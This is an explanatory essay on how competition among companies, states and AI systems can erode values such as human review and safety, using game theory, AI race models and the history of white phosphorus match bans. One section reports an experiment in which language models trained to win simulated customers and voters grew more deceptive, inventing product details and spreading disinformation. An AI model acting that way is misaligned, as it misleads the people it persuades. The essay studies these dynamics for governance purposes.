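# How governance could stop competition between AI-driven actors from eroding human values

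## What value erosion is, and the ways it could be stopped

Value erosion is the gradual loss of something people value because giving it up helps an actor win a competition. The political scientist Allan Dafoe coined the term. The thing lost may be safety, privacy, leisure or human control over decisions. The actors may be companies or states that rely on AI, or AI systems acting on their own behalf. The loss can happen even if nobody wants it, as long as each competitor expects to fall behind if it alone refuses to make the sacrifice.

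Suppose two lenders use AI to decide on loan applications. Both employ reviewers to check the AI's decisions before they go out, and both would like to keep them, because reviewers catch errors and give rejected applicants someone to argue with. But reviewers are slow and cost money. If one lender drops them, it can answer applicants in seconds and charge less, and the other loses customers. Each lender knows the other has the same incentive. So both drop their reviewers, neither gains an advantage over the other, and applicants lose human review.

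Something like this is already happening in software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output of finished code changes with AI. The number of changes each reviewer had to handle roughly doubled, and within months automated tools were reviewing a larger share of the changes than people were. A growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern in open-source AI research code, where humans typically reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points.

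Neither finding proves that rivals caused the change. The company that He and colleagues studied was pursuing a target its own management had set, and a firm may cut review just to save money. It is also unclear how much the company lost. The rate at which developers had to undo changes stayed flat, so if human review mattered only for catching bugs, the company perhaps lost very little. But developers also learn from review. In a survey of developers at a large multinational, reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), 50% agreed that review had become less valuable for learning new approaches, and 28% disagreed. In the same survey, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards design and intent, which many people would call an improvement. Whether a change counts as erosion depends on what people valued about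 what was lost.

Competition has also not settled whether humans should review code. Newman and colleagues note that the company StrongDM forbids human review of its code, while the guidelines of Debian, an open-source project, and OWASP, a security organisation, require it.

### Dafoe's definition

The idea of value erosion began with an argument about safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argued that competitive pressure can lead AI companies to invest less in responsible development than they would without it. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, an essay on research priorities, pointed out that the same argument applies to any value, if keeping it reduces performance and competition is intense enough. As examples, Dafoe suggested that global economic competition could be eroding privacy, relative equality and non-monopolistic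 markets. Dafoe's handbook chapter, also called *AI Governance* (2022), repeats these examples and adds sustainability and decentralised technological development.

Competition can erode even competitive markets, because it happens at more than one level. Dafoe gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who prepared to tell Congress, if anyone proposed breaking up Facebook, that a break-up would weaken a "key asset for America" and strengthen Chinese companies. In this argument, competition between countries is a reason to tolerate a monopoly within one of them.

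The definition also covers the long run. Competition spreads whatever kinds of company, country or AI system do well in it, and Dafoe worries that this could end in lock-in, where bad values become very hard to change for a very long time. Nick Bostrom described similar evolutionary scenarios in 2004. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls the general possibility an "evolutionary future", one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Assadi gives the example of farming. Farmers got more food from the same amount of land than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased. Nearly everyone became a farmer over thousands of years, without humanity ever deciding that this was a good idea.

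### Why it is neither an accident nor misuse

People who study AI risk often sort harms into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where someone uses it unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that this sorting considers only the final cause of a harm. They add structural risk, which comes from the incentives around a technology. A risk is structural if it would not have gone down much had one person been more careful or better-intentioned, because the same pressure would have led someone else to make the same choice.

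Their main case is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the braking off because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. These pressures contributed to what looks like an accident, and better engineers would have faced them too.

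Value erosion is a structural risk, so it can happen even when every system works as designed and every manager means well. Sometimes the actors even foresee it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, one anonymous participant expected market forces to push firms to release models even when the firms understood internally that outsized harms were probable. This is only one person's opinion, but the choice it describes doesn't fit well under either "accident" or "misuse".

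### Three processes under one name

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) discuss competition in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper about what very rapid AI-driven growth would do to the world. They describe three processes that are easy to confuse.

Conscientious actors may lower their own standards to keep up, as the two lenders did. This is a race to the bottom in the strict sense, where each actor lowers a standard because the others do or might, and all end up worse off by their own judgment.

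Reckless actors may also gain ground without any actor lowering its standards. Suppose that lenders with reviewers hold half the market and grow by 10% a year, while lenders without them hold the other half and grow by 20%. After ten years the lenders with reviewers have about 30% of the market, although no firm has changed its policy. This is selection, a change in how common each kind of actor is. Appeals to conscience don't stop it, because the firms that would respond to them are the ones already losing market share.

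Finally, people may hand functions over to AI systems step by step, each time because the AI does the job better. Every step is voluntary and may look sensible at the time. But governments, economies and cultures may come to need people less and less, which would reduce people's influence. Other researchers call this gradual disempowerment. Dafoe's definition of "value erosion" covers all three processes, while MacAskill and Moorhouse reserve the label for this one. They leave open whether such a handover would make people better off in the long run, but claim that competition might bring it about either way.

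### The dilemma in numbers

The table shows why the two lenders end up with an outcome neither wants. Each cell lists lender A's payoff, then lender B's. Higher is better, and the payoffs reflect everything each lender cares about, including reviewers as well as profit.

| | B keeps its reviewers | B drops its reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its reviewers** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A drops its reviewers** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

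If B keeps its reviewers, A gets 3 by keeping its own and 4 by dropping them. If B drops its reviewers, A gets 1 by keeping its own and 2 by dropping them. So A does better by dropping its reviewers whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore drop their reviewers and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping them. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known example of a social dilemma, in which choices that make sense for each member leave the whole group worse off. *AI's slowdown fight isn't just tech's problem, it's every employer's* (Dunham, 2026), a trade press article, reports a workplace expert's view that companies face "their own prisoner's dilemma" over deploying AI.

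A lender that drops its reviewers gains 1 point and lowers its rival's payoff by 2. The rival's loss is an externality, a side effect of one actor's conduct on others. The table leaves out the further harm to applicants. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all held back but no one gains by holding back alone. Persuading only A to bring back its reviewers would change the payoffs from 2 each to 1 for A and 4 for B, and B's applicants would still have no reviewer.

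When there are many lenders, one can also free ride, benefiting from the others' restraint without restraining itself. If human review maintains public confidence in automated lending, a lender that fires its reviewers still benefits from that confidence while its competitors pay for the review.

The same table also describes a price war. Two shops would both like prices to stay high, but each gains by undercutting the other, and both end up with thinner margins. Hardly anyone wants to prevent this, because customers come out ahead. Distinguishing value erosion from ordinary, useful competition therefore requires looking beyond the competitors' payoffs to what other people gain and lose. The lenders are a mixed case because applicants get faster and cheaper loans but lose the human reader, and someone who cared only about price would call the result progress.

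MacAskill and Moorhouse grant that competition drives down costs and favours true and useful ideas in science and culture. Assadi distinguishes competition that someone set up for a purpose, such as elections or a regulated market, from competition that emerged from uncoordinated actions and serves no purpose.

A stronger objection is that history as a whole has gone well for people, despite centuries of military and economic rivalry. Dafoe replies that life did not obviously improve after the agricultural revolution, and that the gains since the industrial revolution may have come from machines making human labour more valuable and from states needing educated, free and supportive citizens. AI could remove both conditions if it replaces more labour than it complements and if governments come to need less support from their citizens. The good record of the last two hundred years is therefore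 weak evidence about a world in which human work is worth little, though this reply does not show that the trend will reverse.

### What a remedy can change

Value erosion comes more from the situation actors are in than from their character, so a remedy has to change some feature of that situation. There are six candidates.

| What changes | Main instruments | Effect on the two lenders |
|---|---|---|
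| The rules | Minimum standards in law; agreements among companies | Neither may go below a set level of human review |
| Whom the rules cover | Trade measures against outsiders | A foreign lender without reviewers cannot undercut them |
| What rivals can see | Inspection by rivals or a third party | Each can check that the other still has reviewers |
| What winning is worth | Taxes, liability, shared gains | Dropping reviewers no longer pays |
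| Which activities are open to competition | Limits on what organisations may hand to AI | People decide on refusals; lenders compete on the rest |
| How many independent deciders there are | A single authority over all competitors | Neither lender sets its own policy |

Colorado is about to try the first of these on a problem similar to the lenders'. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) explains that state rules taking effect in January 2027 presume that an AI score influenced a hiring decision if the employer looked at the score before or while deciding. An employer can rebut this with evidence about what else the decision-maker considered, how much time they had, and whether they had the authority to disagree. The rule targets the kind of empty approval that He and colleagues found, and it applies to the employer's competitors too. But it applies only where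 Colorado law does, which leaves room for leakage, the movement of an activity to places or actors that a rule does not cover.

Rules alone are rarely enough. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say a collective norm needs a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the line, technical means to monitor compliance, and political means to punish violators. Monitoring is difficult between states because an inspection thorough enough to reassure a rival may also weaken the inspected state by exposing its secrets. Dafoe calls this the transparency-security trade-off.

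How much visibility helps depends on the payoffs. With the numbers above, it achieves nothing by itself, because a lender that could see everything its rival did would still do better by dropping its reviewers. If a lender that dropped them alone lost customers' trust and got 2.5 instead of 4, each lender would keep its reviewers as long as it believed the other would, so proof that the other was keeping them would be very valuable. Under the original payoffs, a charge of 1.5 points on any lender that drops its reviewers would cut the 4 to 2.5 and the 2 to 0.5, making it better to keep them whatever the rival does.

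Japan once took gun-making out of competition altogether. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. The ban worked within Japan for roughly two centuries, but it eventually failed because it did not cover other countries. In 1853 an American commodore arrived with steamships and cannon, and Japan had to modernise in a hurry. Dafoe says that technology merely opens the door and "it's military economic competition that forces us through."

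The sea had protected Japan until then. Assadi lists a strong defensive advantage like this as one of three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future, along with world government and strong coordination among many actors. Governments can do little to create such an advantage, so most proposals rely on coordination or on reducing the number of decision-makers. Dafoe warns that reducing the number of decision-makers risks excessive centralisation and, at the extreme, global totalitarianism.

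Assadi also questions whether governance could stop value erosion at all. If competition overrides what decision makers want, it is odd to expect them to stop it by deciding well. This doubt is strongest where competitors cannot coordinate, as with the first farmers. It is weaker for two rival great powers, and much weaker for two lenders under one regulator.

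## How competition wears a value away, and when it does not

Competition wears a value away when three conditions all hold: keeping the value reduces performance, a small gain in performance noticeably raises the chance of winning, and nobody can enforce restraint. All three held for the two lenders, since applicants moved easily to whichever was quicker and cheaper and no regulator required human review. If applicants had refused to borrow from a lender without reviewers, competition would have protected the reviewers instead.

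The condition about winning is a matter of degree. Competitive pressure is how much an actor's chance of winning rises when it gives up a little more of a value while its rivals' behaviour stays the same. There is no pressure when luck decides the outcome, or when one competitor is so far ahead that nothing the others do matters. Pressure is high when rivals are close and small differences decide who wins.

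### How much rivals give up

Economists have worked out how much competitors sacrifice depending on how sharply sacrificing more raises their chance of winning. *Behavior in Contests* (Sheremeta, 2014) reviews the simplest version, a lottery contest that Gordon Tullock proposed in 1980. Each rival gives up some amount, measured in the same units as the prize, and doesn't get it back even if it wins. Its chance of winning is its own sacrifice divided by the total sacrifice. A company that gives up 30 against a single rival's 10 has a 75% chance of winning.

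Suppose the prize is worth 100 and two companies have each given up 10, so each has an even chance of winning. If one goes up to 11, its chance rises to 11/21, or about 52.4%. This adds about 2.4 to its expected winnings, and it gives up only 1 more, so it makes the move. Its rival does the same, and both continue until they have given up 25 each. They stop there because going from 25 to 26 would add only 0.98 to a company's expected winnings, less than the 1 it would give up.

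The general formula comes from the same comparison. Call the prize V, one rival's sacrifice x, and the total sacrifice S. The rival's expected payoff is Vx/S − x. Giving up slightly more raises its expected winnings at a rate of V(S − x)/S² and costs 1 per unit, so it stops where the two are equal. With n identical rivals, S is nx, and solving for x gives

x = V(n − 1)/n².

| Rivals for a prize of 100 | Each gives up | All give up together | Each one's expected gain | Expected gain if nobody had given anything up |
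|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 6.25 | 25 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 | 10 |

All of this sacrifice leaves every rival with the same chance of winning as before. It is also harder to see when there are more rivals. Each of ten rivals gives up much less than each of two would, so any single company looks fairly restrained, but together the ten give up nearly as much as the prize is worth. Doubling the prize doubles every sacrifice, so if AI makes winning more valuable, rivals will give up more even if the slope stays the same.

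In the model, nobody benefits from what the rivals give up. It therefore describes a price war badly, because customers gain the margins that shops lose. It better describes two armies stockpiling weapons, and most AI cases fall somewhere between the two.

To make larger sacrifices count for more in a model of a contest, economists raise each sacrifice to a higher power before comparing them. With a power of 2, a company that gives up twice as much as its rival is four times as likely to win. Two rivals for a prize of 100 give up 25 in total when the power is 0.5, 50 when it is 1, and 100 when it is 2. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021), a paper on the design of contests, notes that rivals together give up the full value of the prize at any power of 2 or more, however many rivals there are, and treats this as a corollary of earlier work.

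At the extreme, whoever gives up the most is certain to win. Economists call this an all-pay auction, because the losers give up their bids too. Hillman and Samet (1987) showed in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders* that the rivals together give up as much as the prize is worth on average, however many compete. No fixed bid is stable, since someone could always bid slightly more, so rivals randomise. For example, two rivals for a prize of 100 each pick any amount from 0 to 100 with equal likelihood, and give up 50 each on average. This result holds only if rivals value the prize equally, don't mind risk and can enter with any bid, however small. Rivals who dislike risk give up less.

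Dafoe reports a lower figure for a two-player contest of this kind: each side gives up, on average, one third of the prize's average value to it. The figure is lower because it comes from the standard textbook case, where each side knows how much it wants the prize but not how much its rival does. A side that doesn't want the prize very much expects to lose, so it bids low. If the prize could be worth anything from 0 to 200 to each side, with an average of 100, each gives up about 33 on average, and the two together give up about 67.

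Dafoe applies this to great powers racing for advanced AI. A leader might think that winning would improve on the status quo by as much as the status quo improves on nuclear war. In this model, that leader should be willing to accept up to a 33% chance of nuclear war to stay in the race. That is a terrible risk, but the leader would still not give up all caution to win.

### Why real rivals may give up more

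These results assume that both sides are rational, understand the game they are playing, and accurately judge how much risk the other is taking. Dafoe expects real races to go worse. Leaders may be facing the situation for the first time, and may care about honour or about beating the other side for its own sake. Each side may also believe that it is acting more safely than its rival, overestimate its rival's recklessness, and take more risks in response.

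Laboratory experiments support some of this. Across 30 contest experiments, Sheremeta found that participants typically spent 72% more than the formula predicts. In some studies they spent so much that they lost money on average. One reason is that people like winning. When Sheremeta ran a contest with no prize, in which participants had to pay for any effort they made, more than 40% still competed.

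Another reason is that people make mistakes. In one of Sheremeta's experiments, groups of four competed for a prize of 120, and the formula predicts that each player will spend 22.5. They spent an average of 29.3 when the limit was 60 and 21.0 when it was 40. Players who calculated perfectly would never have reached either limit, but the lower one still helped because it ruled out the most expensive mistakes. This is mildly encouraging for anyone designing limits on competition, although students playing for modest sums are a poor guide to how boards of directors or heads of government behave.

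*Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Sekeris, 2025) finds that overconfidence can increase or reduce sacrifice, so its effect is less simple than Dafoe's remarks suggest. More overconfidence makes rivals try harder if they overestimate the effect of their own efforts by a little, relative to the number of players, but makes them try less if they overestimate it by a lot. It always attracts more entrants, though, so it could worsen a race by drawing in companies that should have stayed out.

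### An early model of a race to build AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) applied this kind of reasoning to AI safety. It models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

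A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, cutting safety (s) a little raises a team's chance of winning at a rate of 1/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, where e is enmity. But the cut also adds a risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at s = μ/(en), or at total safety if μ/(en) is above 1. With enmity and μ both at 1, the risk of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity cuts the risk to zero for two teams and to 60% for five.

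A higher μ means that skill matters more and corner-cutting less. This always makes the race safer, for the same reason that a flatter slope reduces sacrifice in Tullock's contest. Armstrong and colleagues thought little could be done to raise μ, since the technology largely determines how much corner-cutting helps, but they suggested steering research towards approaches where it helps less.

Surprisingly, knowing more about teams' capabilities can raise the risk in their model. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the risk is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, about 33% if each team knows its own, and about 42% if everyone knows everyone's. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that can see a rival close behind.

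This is not an argument against inspections, which are mainly useful when teams promise to be careful on condition that the others are. The teams here can't make such promises, and they learn about each other's capabilities but not each other's precautions.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but not always. If each team knows only its own capability, and skill matters a great deal, the weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 6, the risk is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Merging AI projects would therefore not always reduce the danger, though Armstrong and colleagues still thought it the more useful intervention overall.

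Nobody estimated μ or e from data, so the percentages only illustrate how the factors interact. The race in the model also ends when one competitor wins, and nothing the losers do afterward matters. The model therefore fits a single decisive invention better than a market where companies release one system after another and many are in use at once.

### How a value can shrink when nobody gives it up

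In all of these models, rivals respond to pressure by changing what they do, but selection works even on actors that refuse to change. Suppose two blocs of countries start at the same size. One grows by 30% a year. The other keeps a value that slows its growth, such as a rule that people must approve important decisions, and grows by 25% a year. After 20 years, the second bloc makes up about 31% of their combined size.

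Now suppose the first bloc grows by 5% a year and the second by 4%. After 20 years the second still has about 45% of the total. Keeping the value reduces growth by roughly the same fraction in both cases (a sixth in the earlier case and a fifth in this one), but erosion is much slower when both blocs grow slowly. The second bloc would fall to a tenth of the total in about 56 years in the fast-growing case and about 230 years in the slow one.

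Many people expect AI to speed up growth, so institutions that once had centuries to notice a gradual shift and respond might have only decades.

A bloc's share can fall even while the bloc grows. In the fast world, the second bloc ends up about 87 times larger than it started, and its citizens may be very happy with the result. Their falling share matters a lot if the larger bloc can use its size to conquer them, outbid them for scarce resources or set the technical standards that everybody has to use. It matters much less if they can defend themselves cheaply and mostly want to be left alone.

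The economist Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes an extreme case in which "ems", human minds copied onto computers, do most of the work, and employers can make as many copies of the most productive workers as they like. Dafoe describes this as a world that loses most of the value that isn't adapted to continuing market competition. If an em insisted on long holidays, employers would make more copies of somebody else rather than persuade that em to give them up.

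### What happened when AI models competed for an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether something similar happens when developers train AI systems to win customers. El and Zou used two small language models that anyone can download and modify, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and gave them three tasks: selling electronics, campaigning for election candidates, and writing social media posts about news events.

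For each product in the sales task, a model read a description and wrote competing sales pitches. Twenty simulated customers each commented on a pair of pitches and chose the one they preferred. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played all the customers, using a different biography for each. The election and social media tasks worked the same way, with simulated voters and users. Each task used 1,024 real products, candidates or news articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

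El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate whichever of two messages most of the audience had preferred, and the reasoning that produced it. In text feedback, it also learned to predict what each audience member had thought about both messages. El and Zou then had trained and untrained versions compete, and used GPT-4o to check the messages for deception and other problems.

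The table gives the results for text feedback. A gain of 5.9 points means the trained model won 55.9% of its contests against the untrained one.

| Task | Model | Gain over an even split | Share of messages with each problem, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | Misrepresentation: 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | Misrepresentation: 2.3% to 2.6% |
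| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | Disinformation: 5.7% to 7.2%; populist rhetoric: 26.7% to 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | Disinformation: 5.1% to 6.4%; populist rhetoric: 23.0% to 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | Disinformation: 1.7% to 4.8%; encouraging harmful behaviour: 1.6% to 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 points | Disinformation: 7.8% to 5.5%; encouraging harmful behaviour: 1.0% to 1.4% |

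Although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, the problems became more common in every case except disinformation in Llama's social media posts. Some of the falsehoods were mundane. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Another reported that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78.

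The training rewarded the models for saying whatever the audience liked, and some of that was false, though nobody in the experiment wanted them to lie. A company that trained a sales system this way could become less honest without any manager choosing that or even noticing. The lenders, by contrast, knew that they were firing their reviewers.

The size of the effect is easy to exaggerate. El and Zou report a 14% rise in misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches, which is about three more misleading pitches per thousand. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose more, by about 31 posts per thousand. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with the 14% rise in deception, though the two figures come from different training methods.

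It's also unclear how much of the deception helped the models win. Under rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's sales pitches gained less than a tenth of a point against the untrained model, but misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. Perhaps some of the rise came from the extra training itself and had little to do with what the audience rewarded. Training other models on randomly chosen pitches would help settle this.

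The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people who had ages, incomes and levels of education but no biographies. Training still helped the models win, and misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still rose, by 18% and 19% on average. But disinformation in the election task didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Counting populism as a harm is also debatable, since it sometimes expresses what voters really think.

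A more basic limitation of simulated audiences is that they can't look anything up. Real customers can return a watch case, write an angry review or go to a regulator. El and Zou tested one trained model on real people, who preferred its product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), so the gain in persuasiveness seems real. But the participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy, and couldn't find out whether one was false.

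This makes the experiment a good test of what happens when nobody enforces honesty, but it is little help in estimating how often honesty goes unenforced. Some enforcement already exists. When El and Zou tried to train a model through OpenAI's service, the service rejected the election material, but they found no comparable restriction on sales or social media.

### When customers want the value

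But competition often improves safety. Car makers advertise their crash ratings, and parents pay extra for safe baby products. A company that neglected safety in these markets would lose customers.

Dafoe's claim concerns only values that trade off against performance, so these examples don't contradict it. Where buyers reward safety, competition protects it. Safety is at risk when buyers can't see it, don't understand it or won't pay for it, because companies compete to give buyers what they want, even when something else would keep them safer. When Ford offered seat belts as a $27 option, only about 2% of its buyers took them.

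Rivals can waste a great deal even when no outsider is hurt. In the contest formula, each rival bears the full loss from its own sacrifice, but two rivals still waste half the prize between them because neither counts the other's loss. So harm to third parties isn't the whole problem, even if, as a more careful sceptic might argue, buyers get as much safety as they are willing to pay for when a dangerous product endangers only them.

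Harm to third parties does make this much worse. Suppose that outsiders bear half the loss from whatever the two rivals give up. Each rival then gives up 50 instead of 25, and together they destroy as much as the prize is worth. So the sceptic is right that protecting third parties should be a priority, and AI that might cause disasters for people who never chose to use it is a clear example of where they need protection.

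Dafoe's reply to the objection from history fits the same account. If industrial economies needed educated and free workers, competition helped spread schooling and freedom for the same reason it now spreads crash ratings. AI could make competition work against both, and a government would then pay for education only out of goodwill or because its citizens could still vote it out.

### Whether patience is enough

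Some people who think about the very long run are more optimistic, because an actor can compete as hard as anyone now and act on its values later. They imagine two civilisations settling space, one that wants to fill the universe with happy lives and one that only wants to expand. The first could expand at almost full speed by sending out probes with instructions to start building good lives once there is nowhere left to go. The instructions would take up a tiny amount of storage. If they slowed the probes by one part in a trillion, the first civilisation would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years.

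In the example of the two blocs, a patient bloc would suspend for 20 years the value that slows its growth, grow at 30% like the other bloc, and then bring the value back. It would then have half of the total instead of 31%.

Postponing a value works better for some values than for others. A bloc can build concert halls later, but later safety measures won't help people who have already died, and later privacy rules won't help people whose secrets are already out. The bloc must also still want the value when the time comes to restore it. After twenty years without human approval of important decisions, it would have officials who had never given such approval and companies with good reasons to oppose its return.

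Computers can help a patient actor preserve its values, since they can copy instructions with far fewer errors than living things copy genes. But the actor would still have to make sure that its successors, including AI systems much more capable than itself, shared its goals. Checking this takes time and effort, so a rival that didn't care what its successors valued could grow faster. Patience therefore shrinks the disadvantage without removing it. The remaining disadvantage depends mainly on how hard it is to verify an AI system's goals, which nobody yet knows.

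### Whether competition favours cooperation

Another optimistic argument is that competition can produce kindness as well as wear it down, because groups that cooperate tend to beat individuals who don't. People evolved under fierce competition, yet they feel affection, play, make friends and get angry at cheats, rather than purely maximising resources. AI systems that compete with each other might come to value something similar, and might be even better at cooperating if they can inspect each other's workings and remember every past betrayal.

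Variety also seems to survive competition in nature. A great many kinds of plankton live in a fairly uniform ocean, even though they compete intensely. When one species does very well, others gain from specialising against it.

The argument depends on conditions that AI might remove. Cooperation benefits parties that have roughly equal power, meet repeatedly, remember how they treated each other and can gain from trade. A single AI system or company that was stronger than all the others combined would have little need to cooperate. People follow rules like "don't steal" partly because working everything out case by case is too hard, so systems that could calculate exactly when betrayal would benefit them might have no use for such rules.

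The more serious problem is that cooperation between AI systems may exclude some people, much as humans' long history of cooperating with each other has done little for chickens. AI systems might treat each other very well because each had something to offer the rest, and people whose labour was worth little would have less to offer.

### Several ways for good values to lose

The question of whether good values can compete combines several problems that call for different solutions.

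In the long run, humans probably can't compete as workers, at least at most jobs, if AI becomes better and cheaper at nearly everything. But human values could survive this. Parents who can't fight well can still keep their children safe by hiring a security guard. Similarly, AI systems could do the work while people decide what it is for.

That arrangement requires AI systems that reliably do what people want, which may take more time or money to build than systems that don't. This extra time or money is often called an alignment tax. Better technical research could reduce it, and a rule that made every developer bear it would stop careless developers from gaining an advantage.

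Other races leave everyone worse off, like the lenders' race or a build-up of weapons that neither army wants. These races are hard to stop in practice, but every participant would gain from promises that the others believed.

The hardest problem, which remains even if all of these are solved, is that some values may be a handicap in themselves. An actor that refuses to lie, won't use methods that cause suffering, or has to protect fragile human bodies has fewer options than one without these constraints. An actor that stops to consider whether it is making a mistake may lose to one that doesn't. The extreme case is an actor that wants growth for its own sake and would use up a galaxy's resources to reach the next one slightly sooner.

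Neither an agreement to slow down nor persuasion can work on an actor that gains nothing it wants by slowing down. Others would have to prevent such an actor from coming into existence or keep it from becoming powerful, and anyone strong enough to do this reliably would also be dangerous.

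## Common minimum standards, from match factories to AI law

A minimum standard is a level of protection that every covered actor must meet and any may exceed. If the law requires the two lenders to keep their human reviewers, neither can win customers by firing them, but both can still compete on price, speed and service.

### How a shared minimum changes the contest

In the lenders' payoff table, dropping the reviewers is worth 1 point more than keeping them, whatever the rival does. A rule that nobody enforces doesn't change that incentive. The expected penalty (the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught) has to exceed 1 point to remove it. A fine of just over 2 points is enough if inspectors catch half of all violators, but the fine has to exceed 10 points if they catch only one in ten.

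The rule also has to be strict enough to change what companies do. In Tullock's contest, two companies competing for a prize worth 100 each give up 25. If a standard limits each of them to giving up 10, each still wins half the time, but its expected gain rises from 25 to 40. A limit of 30 would change nothing, because neither company would give up that much anyway.

The standard still helps if it binds only one of the two companies. Together they give up about 32, compared with 50 if there were no rule. The company outside the rule does best by giving up about 21.6, slightly less than before because its opponent is weaker, and it wins 68% of the time. The company that obeys can expect to gain 21.6, compared with 25 if there were no rule. That loss gives companies a good reason to lobby against rules that their foreign rivals escape.

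Making a standard takes five steps, which the lenders can illustrate:

1. Name the value. Applicants should be able to have a person reconsider a refusal.
2. Find something observable that stands for it. An inspector can't see whether a reviewer thought hard, but can count how many files each reviewer handled in a day.
3. Set the level, such as forty files a day.
4. Decide whom to cover. The rule might exempt small lenders, or include foreign ones that lend to local people.
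5. Appoint an enforcer with the power to open the files and fine the lender.

The second step often causes the most trouble. A lender that has to limit caseloads could hire the cheapest reviewers and let software write their notes. It would comply fully, but applicants would still lose most of what the rule was meant to protect.

### White phosphorus matches

Cheap nineteenth-century matches contained white phosphorus, which let them light on almost any surface. Factory workers who breathed its fumes could develop phossy jaw, a disease that killed the jawbone. Surgeons sometimes had to remove the whole jaw.

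Milder measures did not end the problem. From the early 1890s, British law required factories to report cases of phossy jaw, and Bryant and May, a large manufacturer, was fined in 1898 for neglecting its workers. But according to ENT & Audiology News' *The matchgirls and phossy jaw*, the company kept using white phosphorus and made 36 billion matches a year.

Safer matches already existed. Some used red phosphorus but needed a special striking surface. From 1898 manufacturers could also use phosphorus sesquisulfide, which did not cause the disease and made matches that could be struck anywhere. But a manufacturer that switched alone risked losing customers to cheaper matches, and a country that banned white phosphorus risked losing exports.

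Several countries banned white phosphorus matches on their own. Wikipedia's *Phossy jaw* lists bans in Finland (1872), Denmark (1874) and France (1897). The Finnish ban covered sale as well as manufacture, according to FindZebra's *Phossy Jaw*, so foreign white phosphorus matches could not undercut Finnish ones at home. The French state had a monopoly on matches, so it had no domestic rivals. Acting alone was harder for countries whose factories depended on exports, because a ban at home does not protect sales abroad.

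The International Association for Labour Legislation, a group of reformers, wanted a common ban on white phosphorus matches. A draft treaty of 1905 would have taken effect only if Japan, a major exporter, also joined. Governments later dropped that condition. On 26 September 1906, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Switzerland signed a convention in Bern, promising to prohibit the manufacture, import and sale of the matches.

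Britain did not sign. The Home Secretary, Herbert Gladstone, told Parliament that the government had instructed its delegates not to, and that the reasons were too long to give in an answer (Hansard, 1906). Parliament still passed a ban two years later.

The convention took effect on 1 January 1912, according to the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank (*Convention prohibiting the use of white (yellow) phosphorus*). Ten countries had ratified it by the First World War. Thirteen more, including China, India and Japan, followed after an international labour conference recommended it in 1919, the New Zealand Herald reported in *Phosphorus in Matches* (1924). By then, about fifty years had passed since Finland's ban.

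The United States got the same result with a tax. John Andrews, secretary of the American Association for Labor Legislation, began investigating the disease in 1909 and found more than 100 cases. Many lawyers doubted that the Constitution let Congress regulate how factories within a state made their goods, but it clearly had the power to tax. In 1912 Congress put a tax of two cents on every hundred white phosphorus matches, which made them too expensive to sell. The same law banned importing and exporting them.

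One obstacle was the Diamond Match Company's American patent on the safer ingredient, because a ban would have given the company control of the market. Diamond gave up the patent in 1911 under pressure from President Taft. Congress later tried to end child labour with a similar tax, but the Supreme Court struck it down in 1922, ruling that it was really a penalty.

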